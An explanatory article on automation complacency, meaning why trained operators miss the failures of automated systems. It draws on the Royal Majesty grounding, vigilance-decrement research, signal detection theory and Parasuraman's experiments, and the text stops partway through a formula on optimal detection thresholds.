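# Automation complacency and operator training: why trained people miss the errors of AI and other automation during long use

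## What is a trained person asked to do when a machine does the work?

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise a machine to check it less often than its failures warrant, so that they miss failures or notice them late. Investigators have named it as a contributing factor in transport and medical accidents, and it affects experts as well as novices (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*). The problem now extends to AI systems that read scans, write code or steer cars, because many of them rely on a person to catch their mistakes. Here, *operator* means anyone in that role, such as a pilot, a ship's officer, a radiologist who reads images with software, or a programmer who reviews what a language model has written.

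Automation usually keeps the operator but changes the job. Merritt and colleagues describe the change as a move from active participant to passive monitor. An officer who navigates a ship by hand takes a bearing on a lighthouse, reads the depth, works out a position and marks it on the chart. This work requires him to look at his surroundings, so he will probably notice if something is wrong. Once a computer finds the position and steers, the ship keeps moving whether or not he looks at anything. Looking becomes a separate task that he has to remember to do and that nearly always reveals no problem.

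The operator's remaining job is to wait for a failure and, when one comes, to work out what has gone wrong and take over. If the system fails once in a thousand hours, he gets a thousand hours of practice at monitoring a system that is working correctly. When it fails, he has to reconstruct what it was doing and with which data, neither of which he needed to know a minute earlier. Then he has to do the job by hand, which he may have done rarely of late. While he monitors the system, he usually has other duties competing for his attention, and complacency seems to arise mostly under those conditions.

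### The terms

Definitions of automation complacency vary, but Merritt and colleagues find three conditions in most of them: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. The last condition is a problem because, if complacency exists only where an error followed, the concept can hardly explain those errors, and an operator who never checks a machine that never fails is not complacent. Some researchers therefore compare how often people check the system with how often they should, which requires working out the right rate. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an everyday example from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who wrote in 2016 that he had driven past his exits with the company's Autopilot on because he was immersed in emails and calls.

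*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. In the British Post Office scandal, which Kahn and colleagues retell, users of a faulty accounting system accepted its errors despite substantial evidence against them, and 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution for embezzlement. Automation bias overlaps with complacency, and Kahn and colleagues treat the drop in vigilance as part of automation bias. Failing to monitor a machine is still worth distinguishing from relying on its output alone.

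Either habit can lead to an *omission error*, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a nurse overlooks a patient's worsening breathing because the monitor's alarm stays silent. Either habit can also lead to a *commission error*, in which a person follows wrong advice from the machine, as when a doctor prescribes the dose the software suggests even though the patient's chart rules it out.

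The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in people's detection of rare signals as they watch continuously. A guard at a bank of camera screens is more likely to spot an intruder in the fifth minute than in the fiftieth. *Fatigue* is a reduced capacity for work caused by too little sleep, too many hours awake, or work at an hour when the body expects sleep. A radiologist at the end of a night shift, for example, is fatigued as she reads each new scan. A guard who slept well can still show a vigilance decrement, although people often confuse it with fatigue.

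The aim is *calibrated reliance*, which means relying on a system where it is right and checking it where it is likely to be wrong. For example, an editor might accept a translation program's ordinary sentences but check every name and number herself. This is hard because she has to know where errors tend to occur, and she has few chances to learn this from a system that rarely fails.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

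The cruise ship Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston just after noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island and about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The ship needed 19 feet 6 inches of water and had come to rest in about 11 feet, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995) to shipping associations.

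The officers held valid certificates. The master had spent 32 years at sea, and the chief officer had stood watches on this bridge for 30 of the previous 36 months. The second officer had joined the ship on 1 May but had sailed as an officer since 1984. The weather was clear and the sea was calm.

An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track and corrected for wind and current using positions from a GPS receiver. The navigator tested the equipment before departure and found it in perfect order, and he was probably right. At 12:52, less than an hour after departure, the GPS antenna cable came loose from its connector far enough to interrupt the signal. The signal came back briefly, then failed for good at about 13:11. The investigators could not establish why the cable came loose. It ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where anyone might have kicked it or tripped over it, and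 the crew had painted over it at least twice.

The receiver then switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known position, heading and speed, without correcting for sideways drift. It chirped for one second and showed two small abbreviations on its screen, DR for dead reckoning and SOL, which meant that it had no valid satellite solution. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had never connected it to an external alarm. The receiver also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed the autopilot to read the flag, so it kept steering by the estimates.

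One safeguard looked as if it covered this case. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning position, compared it with the position from the GPS receiver, and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. With a satellite signal that is a sensible test. After 13:11 both positions came from the same compass and the same speed log, so the difference between them stayed close to zero while the ship slid away from both. Wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed it off its track, at an average of roughly half a mile an hour if one divides the 17 miles by the 33 hours that remained. (The NTSB writes of more than 34 hours, which fits the time since departure better than the time since the signal failed.)

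The officers had reason to trust that alarm, because earlier GPS dropouts, which they called "chopping", had usually set it off and made the map on the radar screen jump about. They had learned to wait for the alarm and had stopped reading the letters on the receiver. The NTSB called this a primary/backup inversion, a term the researchers Wiener and Curry had used in 1980 for when people come to depend on a backup warning and neglect the indicator it was meant to back up. In the terms above, the silent alarm led to an omission error.

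Three officers took turns on the bridge, four hours on and eight hours off, so the error lasted through nine watches, including the one that ended on the shoal. The master required them to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plot could only agree with the receiver. An officer was therefore in front of the receiver's small screen about thirty times. The officers all knew what DR and SOL meant, but they all testified that they had not seen the letters.

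On the second evening, the crew began to get evidence from outside the automated system. The chief officer was expecting the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. At about 18:45 a radar target appeared when and where he expected it. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the object itself, but the displays showed the ship on its track, and he told the master that they had passed the buoy. He had probably picked up the AR buoy, which marks a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The coincidence was bad luck, but his decision not to confirm what he had found was a fairly clear case of automation bias, since he later explained that the displays had made confirmation seem unnecessary.

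The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port. The lights were on Nantucket and are not normally visible from the lanes. He acknowledged the reports and did nothing. At about 20:42 a fishing boat tried to radio a cruise ship at a position well to the west of the lanes. The NTSB thought it reasonable that he did not answer, given where he believed he was. The next buoy, BB, never appeared, but when the master telephoned at about 21:45 to ask about it, the second officer said that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not shown the buoy. Inattention does not excuse a false report to the master, but his reliance on the GPS is consistent with the rest of the voyage. Soon after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer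 took no action on that either, and about ten minutes later the ship veered, heeled and ran aground.

Several checks would have exposed the error, and the equipment for all of them was on the bridge or in the chart room:

- Loran-C, an older radio system that fixes a position from shore stations, had a working receiver aboard, and at the grounding site it showed where the ship really was. It normally agreed with GPS to within a mile near Bermuda and to about 500 metres near the US coast. At half a mile an hour the gap would have been plain by the first evening.
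- The echo sounder had an alarm for shallow water. The officers normally set it to 3 metres under the keel, but it stood at zero, the setting for harbour. At 3 metres it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.
- The second officer had cut the range of the one radar in use from 12 miles to 6. When the master ran to the bridge and switched on the other radar at 12 miles, Nantucket appeared less than 10 miles away.

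In testimony about Loran-C, the chief officer recalled comparing the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and finding their positions about a mile apart. Given the drift, the true gap must have been well over ten miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the receivers, and the second officer said it was not his practice to do so.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automation first among the probable causes, along with the company's failure to train them, the design of the system and the second officer's inaction. The second officer had received three weeks of on-the-job instruction, with no classroom or simulator course and no test. He had learned the system by watching it and running it in routine conditions, so he had probably seen few malfunctions. We cannot tell from one accident whether a better course would have kept the ship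 off the shoal, and the NTSB also judged that a properly designed bridge probably would have. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator could lose interest in overseeing a system that works faultlessly.

### Minutes, hours and months

Supervision errors develop over three spans of time, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. The shortest span is the minutes within a single watch, when the vigilance decrement occurs. This decrement depends on *time on task*, which is how long a person has worked at one task without a break, regardless of how well they slept. The Royal Majesty case provides little evidence about it because nobody measured how the officers' attention changed within a watch.

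Fatigue builds over a shift, but the NTSB ruled it out for this accident. The second officer had slept about seven hours after his previous evening watch and napped for two more before his last watch. However, the NTSB based its finding on what the master and two of the officers said about their own rest, and the navigator's testimony did not mention his sleep.

When a machine works reliably through months of routine use, people change what they think they need to check, and they may lose some of their skill at working without it. The grounding mostly fits this pattern. By the NTSB's count, GPS had been reliable on the ship for about three and a half years, and the agency suggested that the officers may have come to see a second source of position as unnecessary. The second officer had been aboard for less than six weeks, so he could hardly have learned this from his own experience of the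 ship. He more likely picked it up from the navigator and the chief officer, who had trained him.

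## Why does detection of rare events fall during a single watch?

Psychologists have measured the vigilance decrement in laboratories since the 1940s. The research began with British aircrews who searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, watching radar screens for small "blips" on long flights. They missed more blips as the watch went on, even though they were thoroughly trained and had an obvious motive to do well. According to the National Academies review *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth took it on. Radar operators were working eight-hour shifts at the time, according to Noyes.

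### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display, a plain white face with a six-inch pointer that moved around it one step a second and occasionally skipped a step. The participant had to report each skip. In *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred.

According to the National Academies, accuracy in the two-hour session fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the remaining 90 minutes. Shalev calls the first drop drastic, which seems strong for a loss of that size. The speed of the decline is more surprising, since across many later experiments it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. On very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes.

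Mackworth also found that participants' performance recovered fully when they rested for half an hour after the first half-hour. In another version, they watched the clock for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but it improved sharply after the only message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. It is unclear whether the encouragement or the interruption helped. A warning that an aircraft was entering a danger zone and that more signals were likely had no effect, so telling people to pay attention is probably not enough. Telling them how well they were doing worked better, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research.

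Some researchers thought the effect was less well established than its fame suggested. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found only a small drop in detection for stationary ones. The drop was larger for signals that required the eye to move or adjust, which he attributed to eye fatigue. Mackworth's pointer moved, so eye fatigue may explain some of his result. Teichner also complained that experimenters gave participants too little practice and rarely established how well participants could detect the signal when fresh.

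The familiar curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, is also an average over many people. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that individuals rarely follow it closely, so an employer cannot use it to predict exactly when a particular operator will start to miss things.

### Sensitivity and criterion

An observer can miss a blip because she cannot tell it from the background, or because she notices something and decides it is not worth reporting. *Signal detection theory* separates these two causes. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction to the theory.

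Suppose a radar screen shows many faint spots. Most are echoes from waves and a few are submarines. Submarines look brighter on average, but some waves look brighter than some submarines. A plot of how often each brightness occurs shows two overlapping bell curves, one for waves and one for submarines. The observer reports every spot brighter than a certain threshold, called her *response criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations.

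Suppose she reports 85% of the submarines (hits) and 5% of the waves (false alarms) at the start of the watch. The top 5% of a bell curve begins 1.64 standard deviations above its centre, so her threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the average wave. Since 85% of submarines exceed the threshold, the average submarine is 1.04 standard deviations above it. d′ is the sum of these two distances, 2.68.

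By the end of the watch she reports only 70% of the submarines. What has changed depends on her false alarms:

| | Hits | False alarms | Threshold above the average wave | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 5% | 1.64 | 2.68 |
| End, if false alarms fall | 70% | 2% | 2.05 | 2.58 |
| End, if false alarms stay level | 70% | 5% | 1.64 | 2.17 |

If her false alarm rate has fallen to 2%, she can still tell submarines from waves almost as well as before, but she needs to see a brighter spot before she reports a submarine. If the rate has stayed at 5%, she is as willing to report as before but has become worse at telling the two apart. Many studies report only the hit rate, which is the same in both cases.

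The remedy depends on whether the observer's criterion or her sensitivity has changed. An observer whose criterion has become stricter could return to her old threshold and again catch about 82% of the submarines, with false alarms back at 5%. A supervisor might prompt this by showing her what she has missed or by making it clear that a false alarm does little harm. An observer whose sensitivity has fallen to 2.17 could also get back to 85%, but only by reporting about 13% of the waves as submarines. Strengthening the signal or slowing the stream of events would be better for her. In one experiment that the National Academies describe, the sounds became louder halfway through the session, and listeners detected more signals from then on.

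A stricter criterion may be a reasonable response to experience. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies which found that participants tend to expect too many signals at first and report too often, then cut back until their reports roughly match the number of signals. Experimenters may have encouraged these high expectations. Teichner noted that practice sessions usually contained signals at a much higher rate than the test. If this explanation is right, an operator who already knows how rarely a system fails would use a strict criterion from the start, so her detection rate would fall less during a watch.

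### What changes during a watch

Researchers have disagreed about this since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found that observers' criterion became stricter and J. Mackworth and Taylor found that their sensitivity fell. The two teams had used very different tasks, and in the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed that the result depends on the task. In one of his experiments, some listeners had to detect a tone inside a burst of noise. Others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with a remembered standard. Sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms both fell in all four conditions, consistent with a stricter criterion, but sensitivity (d′) fell only when listeners relied on memory and the sounds came at the faster rate.

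A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues then seemed to show that sensitivity losses were much more common. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and measured sensitivity fell during the session in the vast majority of them.

Many of those measurements may be misleading. Thomson, Besner and Smilek pointed out in 2016 that participants in most modern vigilance tasks make hardly any false alarms, so the number cannot fall much further when an observer becomes stricter about what she reports as a target. Only her hits fall, and her calculated sensitivity drops even if her actual sensitivity has not changed. To test this, the team asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group also saw some words for animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets and so produced more false alarms. When the team analysed only the targets and these lures,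 the criterion became stricter and sensitivity did not fall. When they included all the other words, sensitivity appeared to fall.

*A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al* (Fraulini et al., 2017) disputed the argument, and Klein and Feltmate agree with its criticism that the argument leaves out much of the earlier literature. The result from a single word task cannot overturn every result in See's collection, but it does show how easily the usual calculation can go wrong.

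In 1963, Jerison and Pickett raised a third possibility, that the observer may stop attending for a while. The radar observer who begins with 85% hits and 5% false alarms might, by the end, be looking away or thinking about something else for roughly one spot in six. Her hits would then fall to 70% and her false alarms to about 4%. The formula would give a d′ of about 2.3 and a stricter criterion, even though her d′ and criterion while she is attending have not changed. A clearer signal would help only if it were strong enough to recapture her attention.

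Researchers distinguish these lapses from the other two changes by varying the signal's strength and plotting how often people report it at each strength. The curve becomes less steep if sensitivity falls, and shifts sideways if people become stricter about reporting a signal. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because people then miss even signals that are obvious to anyone who is looking.

*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) used this method with 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles et al., 2021), an online replication, found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only weak evidence of lower sensitivity.

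Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from 553 people who had done a different task. An earlier analysis had found a highly significant fall in sensitivity, but the new method found evidence of lapses instead. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, similarly found changes in bias, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity. A conference poster by Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, provides similar evidence.

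On present evidence, people miss more signals as a watch goes on mostly because they become reluctant to report them or briefly stop paying attention. Sensitivity may still fall in tasks like Parasuraman's fast memory task. Klein and Feltmate want researchers to repeat the old comparisons between task types with methods that avoid false declines in sensitivity.

Until they do, some useful results will be hard to interpret. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people who received feedback during an 18-minute task kept up their hit rate better than those who did not. Between the first and last blocks, d′ fell by 0.40 standard deviations with feedback and by 1.09 without it. The feedback could have helped by keeping people's attention on the task, without affecting their ability to discriminate.

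### The rival explanations

One family of theories holds that performance declines because close watching is hard mental work that uses up a limited capacity faster than the observer can restore it. This fits the finding that performance declines more when events come faster or targets are harder to see. It also fits a 1981 experiment in which Fisk and Schneider had people practise a detection task over several hundred trials, until it took little effort. The participants' performance then held steady throughout the session.

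Depletion does not explain why a telephone call revived Mackworth's participants, since the call gave them no real rest. It is also unclear what runs out. Glucose is one candidate, but Hemmerich and colleagues cite reports that low blood sugar had no effect on sustained attention. Supporters of the glucose account can reply that the brain draws on stored glycogen, though nobody has shown that this matters for vigilance.

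The opposite view is that watching is too dull to hold anyone's attention, so the mind wanders. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) gave 310 students a ten-minute online task in which they saw a series of digits and had to press a key for every digit except 3. Fifteen times during the task, the students rated how far their attention had strayed, from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task). The average rating rose from about 1.4 in the first third of the task to about 1.8 in the last third, while accuracy fell by about 7%. Students whose ratings rose more tended to lose more accuracy (the correlation between the two changes was −0.48).

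The correlation is fairly strong, but it does not establish that mind wandering caused the errors, and most students still described themselves as largely on task at the end. The task also differed from a watch because the students pressed a key almost continuously. Boredom alone cannot explain why the decline is often worse when signals are harder to distinguish or events come faster. Klein and Feltmate also report a similar decline in jumping spiders, which caffeine reduces and daydreaming is unlikely to explain.

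Thomson, Besner and Smilek tried to reconcile the two views. They proposed that mental capacity stays constant and that the mind wanders by default. In their account, people gradually lose some of the control that keeps this capacity directed at the task, so more of it goes to other thoughts. In support, Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which people whose detection fell more also tended to lose more cognitive control, although the correlation was small. Another study found no loss of control over time, which is hard to explain under this theory. The theory is also vague about why control should weaken if mental capacity doesn't run out.

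*Opportunity-cost* theories propose that people continually weigh, mostly without noticing, what they gain by staying with a task against what they could gain by doing or thinking about something else. On this view, when a watch yields nothing for a long time, its value falls and attention goes elsewhere. Rewards improve performance during a watch, as these theories predict, but Hemmerich and colleagues report that the improvement is brief. It is also hard to see what could have been worth more to a wartime radar observer than finding a submarine. The calculation may be unconscious and favour immediate rewards, but if nobody can observe the costs or the benefits, the theory is difficult to refute.

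Motivation has become a central issue in the most recent work. In *Advances in vigilance research*, the editorial to a collection of new papers, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) argue that greater motivation and interest reduce the decline, and they take this as evidence against depletion. Schwartzman's results, which they cite, only partly support this claim. More motivated students had smaller increases in mind wandering and response-time variability, but motivation had no reliable effect on how fast their accuracy fell. The students also rated their motivation after the task, so those who had done well may have remembered trying harder.

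Both the editorial and Klein and Feltmate's review conclude that no single theory accounts for all the findings. This seems right, but it is a somewhat weak conclusion because a mixture of theories can fit almost any result. Teichner made a similar complaint in 1972. Every theory could explain the decline, and he took this as a sign of how little anyone understood it.

### Does the decline occur in real work?

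Peter Hancock, a psychologist, has argued that the vigilance decrement is *iatrogenic*, a medical word for harm caused by treatment. In his view, experimenters produce the decline by forcing people to watch something meaningless. The complaint that laboratory results do not carry over to real work is old. An early critic named Elliott, cited in a late-1970s report by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, said that realistic simulations of radar and sonar searches had never produced the classic curve. Performance sometimes worsened slowly over a two-hour watch, he said, but more often it did not worsen at all.

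Some laboratory results support Elliott. In experiments by Adams and his associates, participants watched between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours, and their performance declined little or not at all, though they still missed a good many signals. A more complex task does not always prevent a decline. When Jerison asked participants to watch three displays at once, performance fell from the first signal.

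Another FAA experiment came closer to a controller's job, using a display designed to resemble a future, highly automated air traffic control radar. Twenty-six men and 26 women watched 16 targets for two hours, and ten times in each half-hour the letters and numbers beside a target changed. The participants took significantly longer to notice the changes as the session went on, though a late detection is less serious than a miss if there is still time to act.

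The best evidence against a general decline is a study of mammogram reading, cited by Hemmerich and colleagues, in which sensitivity to signs of cancer did not fall with time on task. Radiologists have to reach a decision about each mammogram and usually set their own pace, which also helps in laboratory tasks. That is a more likely reason for the steady sensitivity than the one Hemmerich and colleagues suggest, that the high stakes may have kept the readers attentive. The stakes were high for the radar observers too, and they missed more blips as their watches went on. Steady sensitivity also leaves open whether readers become stricter as a session goes on.

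For security screeners, the evidence both for and against a decline during a watch is weaker. Screeners do miss threats, and Hemmerich and colleagues list these misses among the consequences of inattention, but a count of misses does not show whether they become more frequent late in a session.

Supervising automation is more like the radar watch than like reading mammograms, because the system carries on whether or not the operator makes a decision. Even the hourly plot on the Royal Majesty only required an officer to copy the GPS position, not to judge it. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring in which people became worse at detecting critical events over time. Hancock's objection therefore doesn't hold in general, but he is right that laboratory figures do not transfer directly to work. Mackworth's participants had dozens of signals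 to find each hour, while someone supervising a reliable machine may go months without one.

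## Why do people check a machine less once it has proved reliable?

In Mackworth's clock test, only the participants watched for signals. An operator who supervises automation is usually a backup. The machine looks for faults, and she looks for the few that it misses, often while doing something else. In the early 1990s Raja Parasuraman, who had earlier studied which kinds of watching reduce sensitivity, built a laboratory version of this job with colleagues at the Catholic University of America. It became the standard demonstration of automation complacency.

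### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used a flight simulation on a personal computer, with three tasks in separate windows. Participants manually kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. They also watched four temperature and pressure gauges, which an automatic routine managed.

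Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already described the procedure. In each ten-minute block, a gauge's pointer moved off centre sixteen times. Normally the automated routine caught the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected the gauge within four seconds. When the routine failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The program then reset the gauge without alerting them, so participants who missed a failure would usually never find out.

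Twenty-four adults worked through twelve of these blocks. For some, the routine caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56%). For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both groups detected the routine's failures at about the same rate at first, but their rates had diverged after about 20 minutes. People whose routine had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose routine varied.

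This gap was large enough to make up for a less reliable machine. The varying routine caught about 72% of faults on average and its operators caught 82% of the rest, for a total of about 95%. The better of the two constant routines caught 87.5%, but if its operators caught only a third of the rest, the total would be about 92%.

For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the routine off. People in the constant group then detected more faults than before, but still fewer than the others. In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they detected nearly all the failures whether or not the routine's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them mainly when they had other work.

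One result fits poorly with the usual claim that people check reliable machines less. In the constant group, people whose routine missed seven faults in every block were about as inattentive as people whose routine missed two. The difference was not significant, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. They had borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*, in which a person forms a fixed view of a device at the first meeting and keeps it as long as the device behaves the same way. On this account, people stop checking a machine because it behaves predictably, even if it performs badly.

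The comparison split only 24 participants into four groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Merritt and colleagues cite a later study in which people did detect more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand. Both the level of reliability and its steadiness probably matter.

Even the "reliable" routine missed one fault in eight, which no airline would tolerate. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions by using automation that failed only once in a session. Fewer people caught the failure when they also had manual tasks to do, and fewer caught it when it happened late in the session rather than early. The effect of timing looks like the vigilance decrement, so complacency and the vigilance decrement may well occur together in a real control room.

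### An experiment that found almost no effect

Four years before the 1993 paper, two FAA researchers, Thackray and Touchstone, looked for complacency and mostly failed to find it. In their study, *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two on the same path were at the same altitude. Half the students had a computer aid that pointed out these pairs. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs, one early and one near the end.

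The students with the aid detected 35 of the 40 missed pairs (87.5%), and those without it detected 36 of the same 40 (90%). The researchers had predicted that people would come to depend on the aid and that the harm would grow during the session, but neither happened.

The aid did slow people down at first. Students who had it took an average of 28.2 seconds to find the first pair it missed, compared with 14.1 seconds for those without it. At the second missed pair, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. The gap closed because the unaided students became slower, as people do during long watches, while the aided students stayed slow.

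Each pair stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so even a slow searcher would normally find it, whereas a fault in Parasuraman's simulation lasted ten seconds. If Thackray and Touchstone had allowed only 20 seconds, they would probably have found a difference in detection at the first failure.

The students also had a single display to watch and no manual task such as steering. This agrees with Parasuraman's second experiment, but the instructions differed too. Thackray and Touchstone told their students that backing up the computer was an important part of the job, and suspected that this had kept the students alert. Parasuraman's participants were told to focus on the other two tasks because the gauges would be automated, but also to supervise the automation. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their neglect came from complacency rather than from following instructions.

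### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Students in a laboratory have little at stake and little experience, so researchers repeated the work with professionals. Singh and others reported in 1998 that pilots doing the multi-task simulation, like other participants, detected fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked, it improved their performance and reduced their workload. When it missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to notice the conflict than when they worked without an aid. The researchers also recorded eye movements, and controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who found it.

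Judging by their eye movements, these controllers seem to have missed the conflict mostly because they spent less time looking where it was. Without the eye-movement data, it would be harder to rule out other causes. A controller could look straight at two aircraft and misjudge their paths, or see the conflict and assume that the aid was right to ignore it.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman later described complacency as a matter of *attention allocation*, or how a person divides limited looking and thinking among several tasks. When a manual task and an automated task compete for attention, people tend to attend to the manual one. Someone who neglects the joystick for a few seconds can see the target drift away, whereas neglecting the gauges usually has no consequence.

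Checking the gauges less often can quickly lead to missed failures. Each failure lasts ten seconds. If participants glanced at the gauges at regular intervals and noticed any failure present, those who looked every 12 seconds would catch about 82% of failures, and those who looked every 30 seconds would catch about 33%, which match the detection rates of the two groups in 1993. The participants probably looked more often than this, because real glances are irregular and people don't notice everything they look at. But even a person who looked at a gauge only twice a minute would hardly feel that she was neglecting it.

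People can look at a display without paying attention to it. Merritt and colleagues describe two failed attempts to eliminate complacency by moving the automated display to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid looking at it. Similarly, the officers of the Royal Majesty missed the warning on the GPS receiver while copying coordinates from it.

Some evidence also counts against the simple idea that people neglect the gauges to keep up with their manual work. In the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people with the varying routine caught far more failures than the constant group, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in tracking or fuel management. Either the people with the varying routine had spare attention that the constant group left unused, or the measures of tracking and fuel management were too coarse to detect the effect of a few extra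 glances at the gauges.

Researchers have also tried to explain the pattern with a learning model. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates an operator with a network that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. The simulation reproduces both the fall in monitoring and the recovery after the operator takes back control for a while. This shows that ordinary learning could produce complacency without any self-satisfaction on the operator's part, though it does not show that people learn in this way.

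Trust plays some part in complacency, and Merritt and colleagues cite one study in which people who reported more trust monitored less effectively. But checking also depends on what else a person has to do. An operator with nothing else to do may check a system even if she trusts it completely, and may stop checking one she distrusts when a more urgent task comes up.

The questionnaires also partly explain the weak link. The usual scale for measuring a person's tendency to complacency dates from 1993 and covers confidence in various technologies. One item is whether the person feels safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. The answer is probably a poor predictor of how often that person would check a fuel gauge.

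Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new questions, some about easing one's workload and some about monitoring, and gave them to 475 people online. They also described situations with heavy workloads and asked how often people would check the automation. Only the monitoring questions were related to how often people said they would check, with a correlation of 0.42 in size. The older scale and the measures of general trust in machines added nothing significant. The result is useful, but both measures were self-reports, and nobody in the study had to check anything.

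### Rare targets

Even when people do look, they miss more if there is rarely anything to find. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed about 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed about 30%. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*, where prevalence means the share of items that contain a target.

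When a machine catches most targets, few are left for a person to find. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 bags contain a forbidden object and a machine catches 95% of them. A screener who checks the bags the machine has cleared has ten objects left to find, about one in every thousand bags, compared with one in fifty without the machine.

Part of the explanation is that people learn to stop searching sooner when the answer is nearly always "nothing there". They also adopt a stricter response criterion, meaning they need stronger evidence before they report a target. Using X-ray images of luggage, Wolfe's group found in 2007 that making targets rare mostly changed this criterion and left sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, about the same.

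In the same year, Fleck and Mitroff suggested instead that people might have seen the rare targets but had already pressed the "no" key out of habit. When they let people correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group then allowed corrections in a search of more realistic luggage images, but people still missed many of the rare targets. Hasty key presses explain some of the misses in easy searches, but probably not most of those at an airport.

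The evidence for professionals is mixed. In 2003, Gur and colleagues varied the prevalence of abnormalities in chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known cancers into a clinic's ordinary work, where cancer is very rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half had cancer. Gur's lowest prevalence was still several times that of breast screening, which may explain why his study found no significant effect. The mammogram study is also much closer to the work of supervising a reliable machine.

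Becoming stricter is partly the right response. In signal detection theory, the best threshold depends on how common targets are and on the costs of the two kinds of error. If *p* is the prevalence, an ideal observer reports a target when the evidence favours it by more than

(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

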